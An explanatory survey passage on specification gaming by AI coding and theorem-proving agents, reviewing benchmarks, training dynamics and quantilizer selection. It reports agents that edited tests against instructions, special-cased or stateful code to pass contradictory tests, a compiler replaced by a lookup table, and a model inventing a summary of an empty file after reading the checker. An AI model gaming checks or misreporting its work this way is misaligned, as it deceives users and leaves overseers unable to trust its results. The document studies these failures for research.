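If a specification is misstated, for example by defining the maximum with "at most" instead of "at least", the search cannot find an intended solution. Budget and skill then affect only the chance that it returns anything. The best outcome is that it returns nothing or reports that the specification is wrong. This makes impossible tasks useful for research, because every program that passes is an exploit, so anyone can count the exploits without judging the programs.

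Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks from two existing collections of programming problems. LiveCodeBench contains self-contained puzzles, and SWE-bench contains real issues from open-source projects. The researchers kept each task's description and had a language model change its tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* change alters the expected answer in a single test. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, for example, a test would require 6 for the input (1, 5). A *conflicting* change keeps the right test and adds a contradictory copy, so that the function would have to return both 5 and 6 for that input.

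A SWE-bench task was kept only if both the official fix and the unmodified program failed the changed tests. The final benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback on the tests they failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

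GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The rates were much lower on the LiveCodeBench puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The tests in a conflicting task require two different answers for the same input, so an ordinary function can't pass them. Some agents wrote code that counted its own calls and gave a different answer the second time. Others returned an object that compares as equal to any text, or wrote a special case for the particular test. Many edited the tests, against their instructions. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the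 time.

Passes obtained by editing a test are weak evidence of what a misstated specification accepts, because the model has tampered with the verifier. The one-off results for GPT-5 are better evidence, because OpenAI's models mostly passed those tasks by writing a special case, which produces a program that meets the changed tests.

Models that did better on the original tasks generally passed more of the impossible ones. This makes sense because an impossible task can be passed only with an exploit, so skill can only raise the odds of finding one. But the newer Claude models passed fewer impossible tasks than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues expected harder tasks to lead to more exploits, but models passed the impossible version of a SWE-bench task more often when the original was easier. They suggest that an agent may need to understand the code even to find a shortcut.

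Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the models' average pass rate from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones.

### Large programs and stronger models

Most real tasks have an intended solution, though it may take far more work than an exploit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 such tasks. The smallest was a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines of code in its reference solution, and the largest was an operating system kernel, with about 110,000.

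The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. The researchers also ran held-out tests, which the agents never saw and which combine the same features as a user would. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The reference solutions pass both sets. The *gap* is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

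Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so the differences between them appeared only on the held-out ones. The gap between a run's visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

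Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, had smaller gaps on average. Weaker models matched them on the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones. More search steps, however, did not reliably shrink the gap. With Codex and Claude Code, two of the coding agents, the gap started fairly small and grew in later steps, and the worst cases often got worse.

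This is roughly what the worked example predicts if a stronger model raises the odds of the intended solution more than those of an exploit, while more steps with the same model don't change either. But the steps are not independent draws, because at each one an agent builds on its earlier code and can see which visible tests still fail.

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. A search method called AIDE kept several versions of the program and chose which to develop by their scores on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another was a 2,900-line lookup table of outputs, which the agent had generated by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search had already produced a partly working compiler,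 but AIDE selected the lookup table because the visible test scores didn't show that the compiler was better.

The lookup table is not typical, though. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from programs whose features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its code for joining and its code for grouping did not share information. That program is still an exploit in the broad sense, since it passes the visible tests without doing what its author wanted. But if such programs count, the gap partly measures how hard it is to write a large program, and we would expect large programs to have more faults even if nothing rewarded the agent for passing the visible tests.

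They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, guided by a different and much larger set of tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for AIDE agents on the same task was 55 points. Nearly all the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the tests used in its development had never checked for.

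There are other reasons for caution. The experiment checks programs with held-out tests and doesn't use formal proofs. Task size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). MMLU is a crude measure of programming ability, and the trend is uneven. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three search methods. The gap is also a difference between pass rates, so it doesn't measure the share of accepted programs that are exploits.

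In an earlier study by the same team, included with *SpecBench*, agents ended up with exploits on more tasks when they had a larger budget, but exploits did not necessarily make up a larger share of the apparent successes. The agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. They could measure each piece in isolation, and the researchers then checked whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The percentage of tasks with a speedup in isolation but none in training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Because this is a percentage of all tasks, including any that the agent had not yet sped up at all, it can rise with the budget even if the share of exploits among the apparent successes stays the same. The chance of ending up with an exploit rises in the same way in the random-draw model. To show that the share rose, we would also need the number of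 real speedups at each step.

### A loophole that one prover used

In one case from formal mathematics, a smaller model relied on a loophole more than a larger one did. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a pair of language models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, that write proofs in Lean. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the small model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one did not. PutnamBench is a collection of problems based on a university mathematics competition. The small model often used a technique that was noticeably absent from the large one's proofs, and the researchers presented this as a skill.

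On the Lean community's chat forum, Jason Rute (2025) called this suspicious, because the technique could trigger a bug in Lean that made an unfinished proof look complete. He asked the models' developers to recheck every proof they had claimed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three of the claimed proofs involved the bug. Two were PutnamBench proofs by the small model. The third was for a problem from another collection, and it is less clear which model wrote it, so the large model may also have been affected. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), a later theorem-proving project, a revised version of the DeepSeek paper reports results with the bug fixed.

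Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran three small provers on PutnamBench and checked whether each accepted proof depended on an unproved assumption. Only the small DeepSeek model produced any that did.

| Attempts per problem | Invalid proofs, independent attempts | Invalid proofs, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

The number of invalid proofs rose with the budget, as the random-draw model predicts for exploits. The tree search, which uses earlier results to decide where to look next, produced more invalid proofs, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search method.

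The other two provers were about the same size and had no invalid proofs, so a lack of strength can't fully explain the invalid proofs. Training probably matters more. Ren and colleagues trained the small model partly on the large one's output, then gave it the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded any proof that Lean accepted. That could have reinforced an exploit in one model that the other rarely tried. The bug was in the verifier, whereas the argument about ratios assumes a sound one. The case is therefore evidence that two related searches can differ greatly in how likely they are to try the same exploit, but not that a theorem statement admitted the exploit.

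### Training models to reason

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users or developers did not intend. In one, a model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid sales to meet its quota. In another, it has to complete several tasks, including summarising an article, but the article file is empty and the checking script tests only whether the answer is in the right format.

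They compared four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair had received additional reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It exploited its tasks more often than the first in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the settings without code and by 301% in those with code.

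Some of this increase comes from greater ability. The models without the extra training had more trouble with complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file, and a model has to make some progress before it can cheat.

In most of these eight settings, honest behaviour can't earn the high score. No set of valid sales meets the quota, and no honest summary of a missing article exists. A stronger model can then reach the high score only through the exploit, as in *ImpossibleBench*. Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, where a program can pass every test honestly and stronger models get closer to it. Greater strength can therefore lower the share of exploits on tasks that a model can nearly solve and raise their number on tasks that it can't.

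Letting models reason for longer had a smaller and less consistent effect. The researchers compared limits of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (word fragments) on six models. All six exploited their tasks more often at the higher limit, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits, and two Claude models had their highest or joint highest rate with no reasoning at all. More reasoning is in one sense a larger budget, but it also changes what the model eventually proposes, and these results don't show a consistent direction for that change.

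### Models that know what was meant

The random-draw model assumes that the author's intent doesn't affect the search. This is true of a program that tries expressions in order of size, but a language model reads the request as well as the tests. One could object that a capable model will aim for the intended solution, however many exploits the specification accepts.

There is good evidence that models can often tell when a task is contradictory. Zhong and colleagues gave models the same conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, which can be passed only by an exploit, with four different prompts. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the tasks, and GPT-5 passed as many as 92%. With the strictest, which told them to stop and report contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to the models' results on the original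 tasks, so GPT-5 could apparently recognise the contradictions even when it exploited them.

The loosest prompt told the models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so it is not entirely clear that passing was wrong when the two conflicted. But the next prompt left out the request to pass the tests, and the rates stayed above 85%.

Giving models a way out had a similar effect. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the option to stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero. A search that draws candidates blindly would match a changed test equally often whether or not anyone hid it, so these models were writing their code to fit the tests. (Hiding them also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks.)

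A transcript from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues shows the same thing in a single run. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article file was empty, then read the script that would check its answers. After seeing that the script checked only the format, it made up a summary of the missing article.

Other transcripts are harder to interpret. In one SWE-bench task, a project needed to stop using some outdated option names, but the changed test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and justified this as compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not determine whether such explanations were excuses or misunderstandings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models with the extra reinforcement learning more often mentioned that a high score was possible without doing the task, but the earlier models may have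 followed the same reasoning without writing it down. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also acknowledge that the right behaviour may be ambiguous in some settings, although most settings had at least one model with a low exploit rate, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough to follow.

The assumption of indifference therefore holds for the verifier but not for a language model. A model's proposals depend on how it understands the request and whether it acts on that understanding, and the prompt results show that whether it acts can change even when its understanding doesn't. The formula for the share of exploits still applies, but the odds used in it depend on both the model and its instructions. An exploit rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's rate with another.

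Instructions also have limits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit that each setting allowed. This lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the settings based on programming puzzles. The researchers could name each exploit because they had designed the settings. A developer who doesn't know what the specification accepts by mistake can only ask the model in general terms to do what was meant.

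## Training and selecting on acceptance

In the random-draw model, the probabilities of proposing an exploit and an intended solution are fixed. Reinforcement learning that rewards accepted solutions changes these probabilities by making those solutions more likely. A developer can also select among the accepted solutions, for example by keeping the fastest program. Training and selection can each raise or lower the chance of ending up with an exploit.

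### How one training step moves the odds

Suppose a model answers a single question by drawing from a finite list of answers. It stores a number called a *logit* for each answer and draws each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its logit. This is a *softmax policy*. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest.

The list contains one exploit with probability pE and one intended solution with probability pI (the u and i of the random-draw model, which now change over time). The verifier rejects everything else, so the average reward, J, is pE + pI. Training by *policy gradient* moves each logit in proportion to its effect on J. Raising the exploit's logit increases the exploit's probability at a rate of pE(1 − pE) and decreases the intended solution's at a rate of pE·pI, so J increases at a rate of pE(1 − J). The same calculation gives pI(1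 − J) for the intended solution.

The logarithm of the odds pE/pI is the difference between the two logits. With step size η, one training step therefore changes the log-odds by

η(pE − pI)(1 − J).

The more likely answer increases its lead because the model proposes it more often and so receives more reward for it. The drift slows as J approaches 1 and there is less reward left to gain. The formula does not depend on which answer the author intended.

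Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this for GRPO, a common training method that draws a group of K answers to each question and scores each answer against the group's average. They find that the expected change in the log-odds between two accepted answers is proportional to K times the difference in their probabilities. GRPO also divides the scores by the spread of rewards within the group. In the idealised case, this rescales every logit's change equally, so it affects how fast the odds move but not the path they take.

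They are concerned that training makes a model drop good alternative solutions, so both of their answers are right. The result also applies to an exploit and an intended solution, because the verifier also rewards those two equally. In a toy experiment with three accepted answers, the one that was most likely at the start came to dominate. When all the answers started with equal probability, training still settled on whichever accepted answer the early samples happened to favour.

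The formula compares individual answers, so its prediction can differ from one based on how common each kind of answer is. In the earlier example, the search proposes the maximum 10% of the time and each of 23 exploits 1% of the time. If each program has its own logit, the maximum's logit rises ten times as fast as any exploit's. Training on acceptance then lowers the share of exploits, even though together they were initially more than twice as common as the maximum.

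### Training that keeps the odds fixed

*Natural policy gradient* measures step size by the change in probabilities rather than in logits. For a softmax policy, this cancels the factor that favoured the likelier answer. Every accepted answer's logit rises by η(1 − J), so the gap between the logits of the exploit and the intended solution stays constant.

Suppose the exploit starts at 2% and the intended solution at 0.2%, and a single rejected answer takes up the rest. The table follows both kinds of training in very small steps. (Under plain policy gradient, the two logits θE and θI rise in the ratio pE to pI, so e^(−θE) − e^(−θI) stays constant. The sum of all the logits also stays constant, and these two facts determine the path.)

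| Accepted in total | Exploit, plain gradient | Intended, plain gradient | Exploit, natural gradient | Intended, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 0.8% | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 81.8% | 8.2% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.17% | 90.0% | 9.0% |

Under natural gradient, exploits outnumber intended solutions ten to one in every row. Exploits grow from 2% to about 91% of everything the model writes, but they make up 91% of the accepted answers throughout. Keeping only the accepted answers and training the model to reproduce them exactly would give the same result.

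With the plain gradient, the odds of the exploit against the intended solution go from 10 to 1 to about 600 to 1. The intended solution's probability rises at first, as the rejected answer's falls, and then drops as the exploit's grows. If the rejected probability were spread over many answers instead of one, the odds would favor the exploit even more.

Developers often train with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For this kind of training, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives that an accepted answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. If the proportion is the same for the exploit and the intended solution, the odds between them don't change. The paper also proves that a more probable accepted answer is more likely to gain at all, so the odds can still shift if only one of the two gains.

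Lochab and colleagues propose a remedy that spreads probability evenly over the accepted answers. On three models, it raised the average chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO, and single-attempt accuracy stayed within about two points of GRPO's. With a faulty specification, the same remedy would push the share of exploits in a model's output towards their share of all accepted answers. The faulty specification of maximum accepts 24 functions, 23 of which are exploits, so the share would approach 23 in 24.

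### Assumptions that real training breaks

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran plain policy gradient in nearly the setting of the derivation, with one logit for each answer template in a fixed pool. Ray built faulty checkers, such as one for arithmetic that accepted a response with a wrong final answer if the right number appeared earlier. After training with the faulty arithmetic checker, the average reward was 0.972, but a stricter checker accepted only 0.169 of the answers. After training with the strict checker, both figures were 0.906, so the method could learn correct answers when only those earned a reward. Ray notes that the experiment used synthetic templates and does not estimate how often a neural network would learn exploits.

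A language model uses the same parameters for all programs rather than a separate logit for each, so rewarding x + y also makes y + x more likely. This reward may even make the correct maximum more likely, if the model learns something general about writing valid Dafny. The derivation doesn't determine the net effect.

Real training also works from small groups of samples rather than exact averages. With groups of eight, an intended solution with probability 0.2% appears in about 1.6% of groups and gets no direct reward in the rest. If the verifier accepts 2.2% of answers, about 84% of groups contain no accepted answer and give no signal. Lochab and colleagues point out that in a group of K samples, an answer much rarer than one in K usually goes unsampled, loses probability to the answers that do get rewarded, and is unlikely to recover.

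The derivation also treats each question separately. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked how many different final answers a model tried during training. The number fell on both solved and unsolved questions, which the paper attributes to the model's concentration on fewer answers spreading from the solved questions to the unsolved ones. An exploit learned on tasks with weak specifications could presumably spread in the same way to tasks with sound ones. The verifier would reject the exploit there, but the model would try fewer alternatives.

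### A model that learned to return 0

In a master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters using rewards based on Dafny's verdicts. The tasks were programming problems translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 held out. Each gave a description, a formal contract and an empty program body to fill in. The model wrote eight programs for each training task. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A program that altered the contract or used a statement such as "assume false" also earned 0, so the model could mainly exploit the specifications rather than the verifier.

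The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 2.2% of the maximum to a peak of 58.1%. Because of the partial credit, 58.1% means the verifier accepted between 53% and 58% of the programs, and the initial 2.2% could have come entirely from programs that compiled but that the verifier rejected. By the end of training, the reward had reached 75.2% on the training tasks but had fallen to 53.9% on the held-out tasks.

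Tan then looked at the programs that earned the reward. In one task, Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model's program was a single statement that set the result to 0, and Dafny accepted it for every permitted input. This program needed no proof steps, whereas the intended program would have needed an algorithm. The formula predicts that the easier program would win if the model tried it more often to begin with.

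Another task asked for the farmland left over after building roads, and its specification included a helper function that computed this. The model's program called the helper and returned its value. This case is harder to classify because the program gives the right answer on every input, and a user who wanted the number would call it an intended solution. Tan wanted the model to learn to do the calculation in its own code, and therefore counts the call as an exploit of the specification. The count of exploits depends on whether the task is meant to produce a correct program or to teach the model to write the calculation itself.

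Tan drew these examples from the five held-out tasks whose outputs the training system had logged, and calls the inspection diagnostic, not exhaustive. Five of 265 tasks are too few to estimate the share of exploits. Tan also defines a "hack rate", the fraction of verified programs that change the contract or use a forbidden statement, but it misses the program that returns 0, which does neither and would count as a success.

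The share of exploits among verified programs before training would have been hard to measure, because an average reward of 2.2% over 265 programs means that at most five verified. So the experiment doesn't show whether training raised the odds of exploits relative to intended solutions, as plain policy gradient would, or increased both by the same factor. The logged programs became shorter and more alike during training, which suggests concentration on exploits, but programs would also become more alike if the model settled on one correct program per task.

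Tan responded by filtering the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 to score each one for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. The filter cut the full benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks to 1,149. It kept only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, the source of the first run's tasks, a smaller proportion than from any other source. But it also removed tasks that were too easy, so the number removed doesn't show how many specifications were weak.

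When the same model was trained on the filtered tasks, its average held-out reward rose from 0.3% to a peak of 24.7%, then fell to 9.7%. The filtered tasks were also harder and required a different answer format, so the gap between 58.1% and 24.7% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploits.

Filtering also removed much of what the model could learn from. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. Tan gives the chance that a group of K answers includes both passes and failures as 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that one answer verifies. With eight answers, that chance is more than 99% for a task the model passes half the time, but less than 8% for a task it passes 1% of the time. Weak specifications are useful for training in this narrow sense, since a model can pass them from the beginning. A later run on the filtered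 tasks verified 31.1% of them, but it used a larger model and allowed up to four attempts, with the verifier's error messages provided between attempts.

### When the model writes the specification

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task by giving the model a finished Dafny program and having it write the specification, along with any proof steps. The verifier then checks that the program meets the specification. The model can exploit this check by writing a vacuous specification, with the postcondition "true" or the precondition "false", which any program meets.

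Huang and colleagues tell weak specifications from accurate ones by running the program on some inputs, changing the outputs, and checking whether the specification rejects them. One of their programs returns the largest element of an array, which for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is 5. They pair that input with wrong outputs such as 3, 14 and 100. An accurate specification rejects all of them. The specification "the result is at least every element", which has the same fault as the two-condition maximum, rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100.

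The reward has four parts. A specification earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's answer, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the fraction of wrong outputs it rejects. A vacuous specification would earn 0.50, whereas a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20. Huang and colleagues feared that the model would settle on vacuous specifications and need many updates to return to useful ones, so they give vacuous specifications a reward of 0.

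Extending the derivation to unequal rewards supports their worry. If the exploit earns rE and the intended solution rI, and J is still the average reward, one step changes the log-odds of the exploit against the intended solution by η[pE(rE − J) − pI(rI − J)]. Suppose the model writes a vacuous specification 2% of the time, for a reward of 0.50, and an accurate, verified one 0.2% of the time, for a reward of 1. The vacuous specification's logit rises about five times as fast, even though it earns half as much. Once vacuous specifications dominate, the odds start to shift toward the accurate one, but the log-odds change by only about η·pI per step, which is tiny while pI is. If the vacuous specification earned 0 instead, its logit would fall from the first step.

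Huang and colleagues did not test the penalty separately, but they tested two other parts of the reward on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the average fraction of wrong outputs rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verifying, that fraction rose to 29.4%, but the model had learned to write strict specifications that it could not prove, and its specifications verified less often than before reinforcement learning.

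The method measures a specification's accuracy against what the program does rather than what its author wanted, so an accurate specification of a buggy program will describe the bug.

### Choosing the best-scoring solution

People who have several accepted solutions often rank them by speed, length or a judge's rating and keep the best. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) analyses a cautious form of this. A *quantilizer* ranks the outputs of a baseline distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 10% it picks from the best tenth.

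A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of baseline outputs makes each of them 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline, and makes every other output impossible. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma that no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. So if a fraction e of the baseline outputs are exploits, at most a fraction e/q of the quantilizer's outputs are. With e = 1%, keeping the top 10% gives at most 10% exploits, but keeping the top 1% raises the bound to 100%, which is no protection.

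*New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the result for costs in general. The expected cost is at most 10 times the baseline's when choosing from the top 10%, and at most 100 times when choosing from the top 1%. The bound on exploits is the special case in which an exploit has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0.

Keeping the best of n samples has a similar bound. It can return an exploit only if at least one of the n samples is an exploit. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which is at most n·e, where e is the chance that a single sample is an exploit. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* recommends this method as simpler than quantilizing and almost as good.

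The bounds hold for any score, but the actual share of exploits depends on how exploits score. In the table, e is 1%.

| How exploits score | Top 10% | Best of 10 | Top 1% | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every intended solution | 10% | 9.6% | 100% | 63% |
| The same as intended solutions, on average and at the extremes | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One in ten above every intended solution, the rest below | 1% | 1.0% | 10% | 9.5% |
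| Below every intended solution | 0% | almost 0% | 0% | almost 0% |

A quantilizer reaches its bound when every exploit makes the cut, as in the first row. In general, if a fraction s of the exploits make the cut, exploits make up e·s/q of the selected outputs. Selection therefore raises the share of exploits when they make the cut more often than outputs in general (s > q), and lowers it when they make the cut less often (s < q).

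The third row is the easiest to misread. Choosing at random from the top half would cut the share of exploits to 0.2%, because nine in ten exploits score badly. Choosing from the top 1% would raise it to 10%, because the few exploits that score well outrank everything else. A developer who tried mild selection and saw fewer exploits could easily conclude, wrongly, that stricter selection would reduce them further.

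For the faulty maximum, two reasonable scores give opposite results. If the developer prefers short programs, the exploit x + y ranks above the conditional that computes the true maximum. If the developer instead prefers programs that return smaller numbers on a set of trial inputs, the true maximum ranks first, because every accepted program returns at least the maximum. In the *SpecBench* run that kept a lookup table over a partly working compiler, the score favoured the exploit.

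### What the bound needs

The bound is useful only if exploits are rare in the baseline. In the example with 2% exploits and 0.2% intended solutions, exploits already make up 91% of the accepted answers, so e/q is more than 1 for any q below 91%. Selection can help there only if the score favours intended solutions.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best strategy of its kind. In the commenter's paraphrase, someone who knows nothing about the true cost except that the baseline's expected cost is bounded can't do better than to quantilize. Carey shows that this holds if the score can overstate an output's value by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If overstatement is limited but understatement isn't, either copying the baseline or maximising the score has the best guarantee instead. If both errors are unlimited, only copying the baseline has any guarantee.

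Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car had to reach a finishing line but scored points for being far to the right, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of human demonstrations also did substantially better than imitating all of them, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the experiment doesn't show that the guarantee explains the quantilizers' gains.

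According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated situations. The bound applies to a single choice, so a hundred choices, each with up to a 10% chance of an exploit, could produce up to ten exploits on average.

Training on selected outputs is more damaging than selection alone because each round's exploit rate becomes the next round's starting rate. Suppose a developer keeps the best of every ten outputs, trains the model to reproduce the ones kept, and then repeats the process. If exploits always score highest and start at 1% of outputs, they make up 9.6% after the first round and 63% after the second, the same as keeping the best of 100 in a single round. The bound after k rounds is e·n^k, which reaches 100% in the second round when n = 10, so it guarantees nothing from then on.

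## What repairing a specification does to the ratio

An author who notices an exploit usually adds a requirement that rules it out. Suppose the requirement removes a fraction a of the exploits and a fraction b of the intended solutions. If there were U exploits and I intended solutions, (1 − a)U and (1 − b)I remain, so the repair multiplies the ratio by (1 − a)/(1 − b). The ratio falls only if a is larger than b. The same formula gives the change in the weighted ratio if a and b are the fractions of search weight that the requirement removes from exploits and from intended solutions.

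A requirement that removes half the remaining exploits and no intended solutions halves the ratio, so ten such requirements reduce a ratio of 1,024 to 1. But a requirement that removes half the exploits and 80% of the intended solutions makes the ratio 2.5 times as large, even though fewer exploits remain.

### Which exploits a repair removes

The faulty specification of the maximum accepts 24 functions when x and y are 0 or 1 and the result is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the author adds "the result is at most x + y". The result must now be 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (0, 1) and (1, 0), but it can still be 1 or 2 on (1, 1), so only the maximum and the sum remain. The clause removes 22 of the 23 exploits and no intended solution, so the ratio falls from 23 to 1.

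If a search draws each function with equal probability, the chance that its first accepted function is an exploit falls from 96% to 50%. The search also takes longer, because it now draws an accepted function about once in 40 attempts instead of once in 3.4.

A search by size gains nothing. Over all natural numbers it returned x + y before the repair, and x + y is never more than x + y, so it returns the same program afterwards. (If the inputs are only 0 and 1, the constant 1 also meets the faulty specification and is even shorter. The new clause removes it, because 1 is more than 0 + 0, and the sum takes its place as the shortest.)

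Suppose the author instead adds a single test requiring the result 1 on the input (1, 1). This test removes only 12 of the 23 exploits and leaves a ratio of 11. But it eliminates every previously accepted expression without a conditional, because any sum that contains both x and y is at least 2 on that input. The shortest accepted expressions are then the two conditionals that compute the maximum. In the table, the second column counts functions on the inputs 0 and 1, and the other two columns refer to expressions over all natural numbers.

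| Added requirement | Exploits left of 23 functions | Exploits left of 588 expressions up to size 7 | What a search by size returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 588 | x + y |
| At most x + y | 1 | 74 | x + y |
| Result 1 on (1, 1) | 11 | 0 | the maximum |
| Equal to x or y | 0 | 0 | the maximum |

The 74 expressions that survive the second row's clause are all ways of writing x + y, some with added zeros. In the language of seven symbols, random texts compute the sum about 315 times as often as the maximum, so the weighted ratio after this repair is still at least about 315. The repair looks nearly perfect if you count functions, but either of these searches would still return the sum. A repair therefore helps most if it removes the exploits that the search proposes most often, which are easiest to identify by running the search and reading what it returns.

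### Repairs that go too far

A requirement can reject correct programs along with exploits. If an author asks for a list without duplicates and adds that the result must be in increasing order, every program that keeps the original order fails, including those the author would have been happy with. Even a requirement that all correct programs meet can remove some of them from the satisfying set. The verifier has to prove the new clause as well as the old ones, and if it can't find the proof for some correct programs, those programs are rejected and b is above 0.

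At the extreme, b is 1 and no intended solution is left, as when a test contradicts the task description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such contradictions before a coding agent starts work. One language model turns the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, a second translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. If the specification fails a translated test, Lean checks a proof that no program can satisfy both.

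They ran the tool on SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description, as Zhong and colleagues did for their impossible tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the tool reported a conflict on 57% of the altered tasks and had a Lean proof for 51%. It wrongly reported no conflict on 8% and reached no verdict on 35%. It also reported conflicts on 6% of the unaltered tasks. A panel of five model judgments, with no proofs, missed 40% of the conflicts. A Lean proof shows a real conflict only if the translation behind it is faithful. The researchers audited 60 proofs and judged 52 of the translations faithful.

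Because Biyani and Dvijotham planted these conflicts, the figures measure how well the tool detects a contradiction, not how many ordinary tasks have a faulty specification. The running example has the opposite fault, and the tool would find no conflict there because the true maximum meets the two faulty conditions as well as the description.

### How many checks a space needs

In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987) derived a bound on how many checks are enough to rule out bad candidates in a space of a given size. Suppose the space has N candidates, and each check draws an input at random and compares the candidate's output with the right answer. A candidate that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of the inputs passes one check with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most N such candidates, so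 the chance that any of them passes all the checks is at most N(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than N·e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

In the small example, N is 81, and every wrong function is wrong on at least one of the four inputs, so ε is 1/4. For a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 30 checks. Fewer would do, since 16 random checks have a 95% chance of including all four inputs, and one check of each input would always be enough. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, with ε at 1% and the same chance of failure, the formula gives about 70,000 checks. Each extra bit of program length adds about 69.

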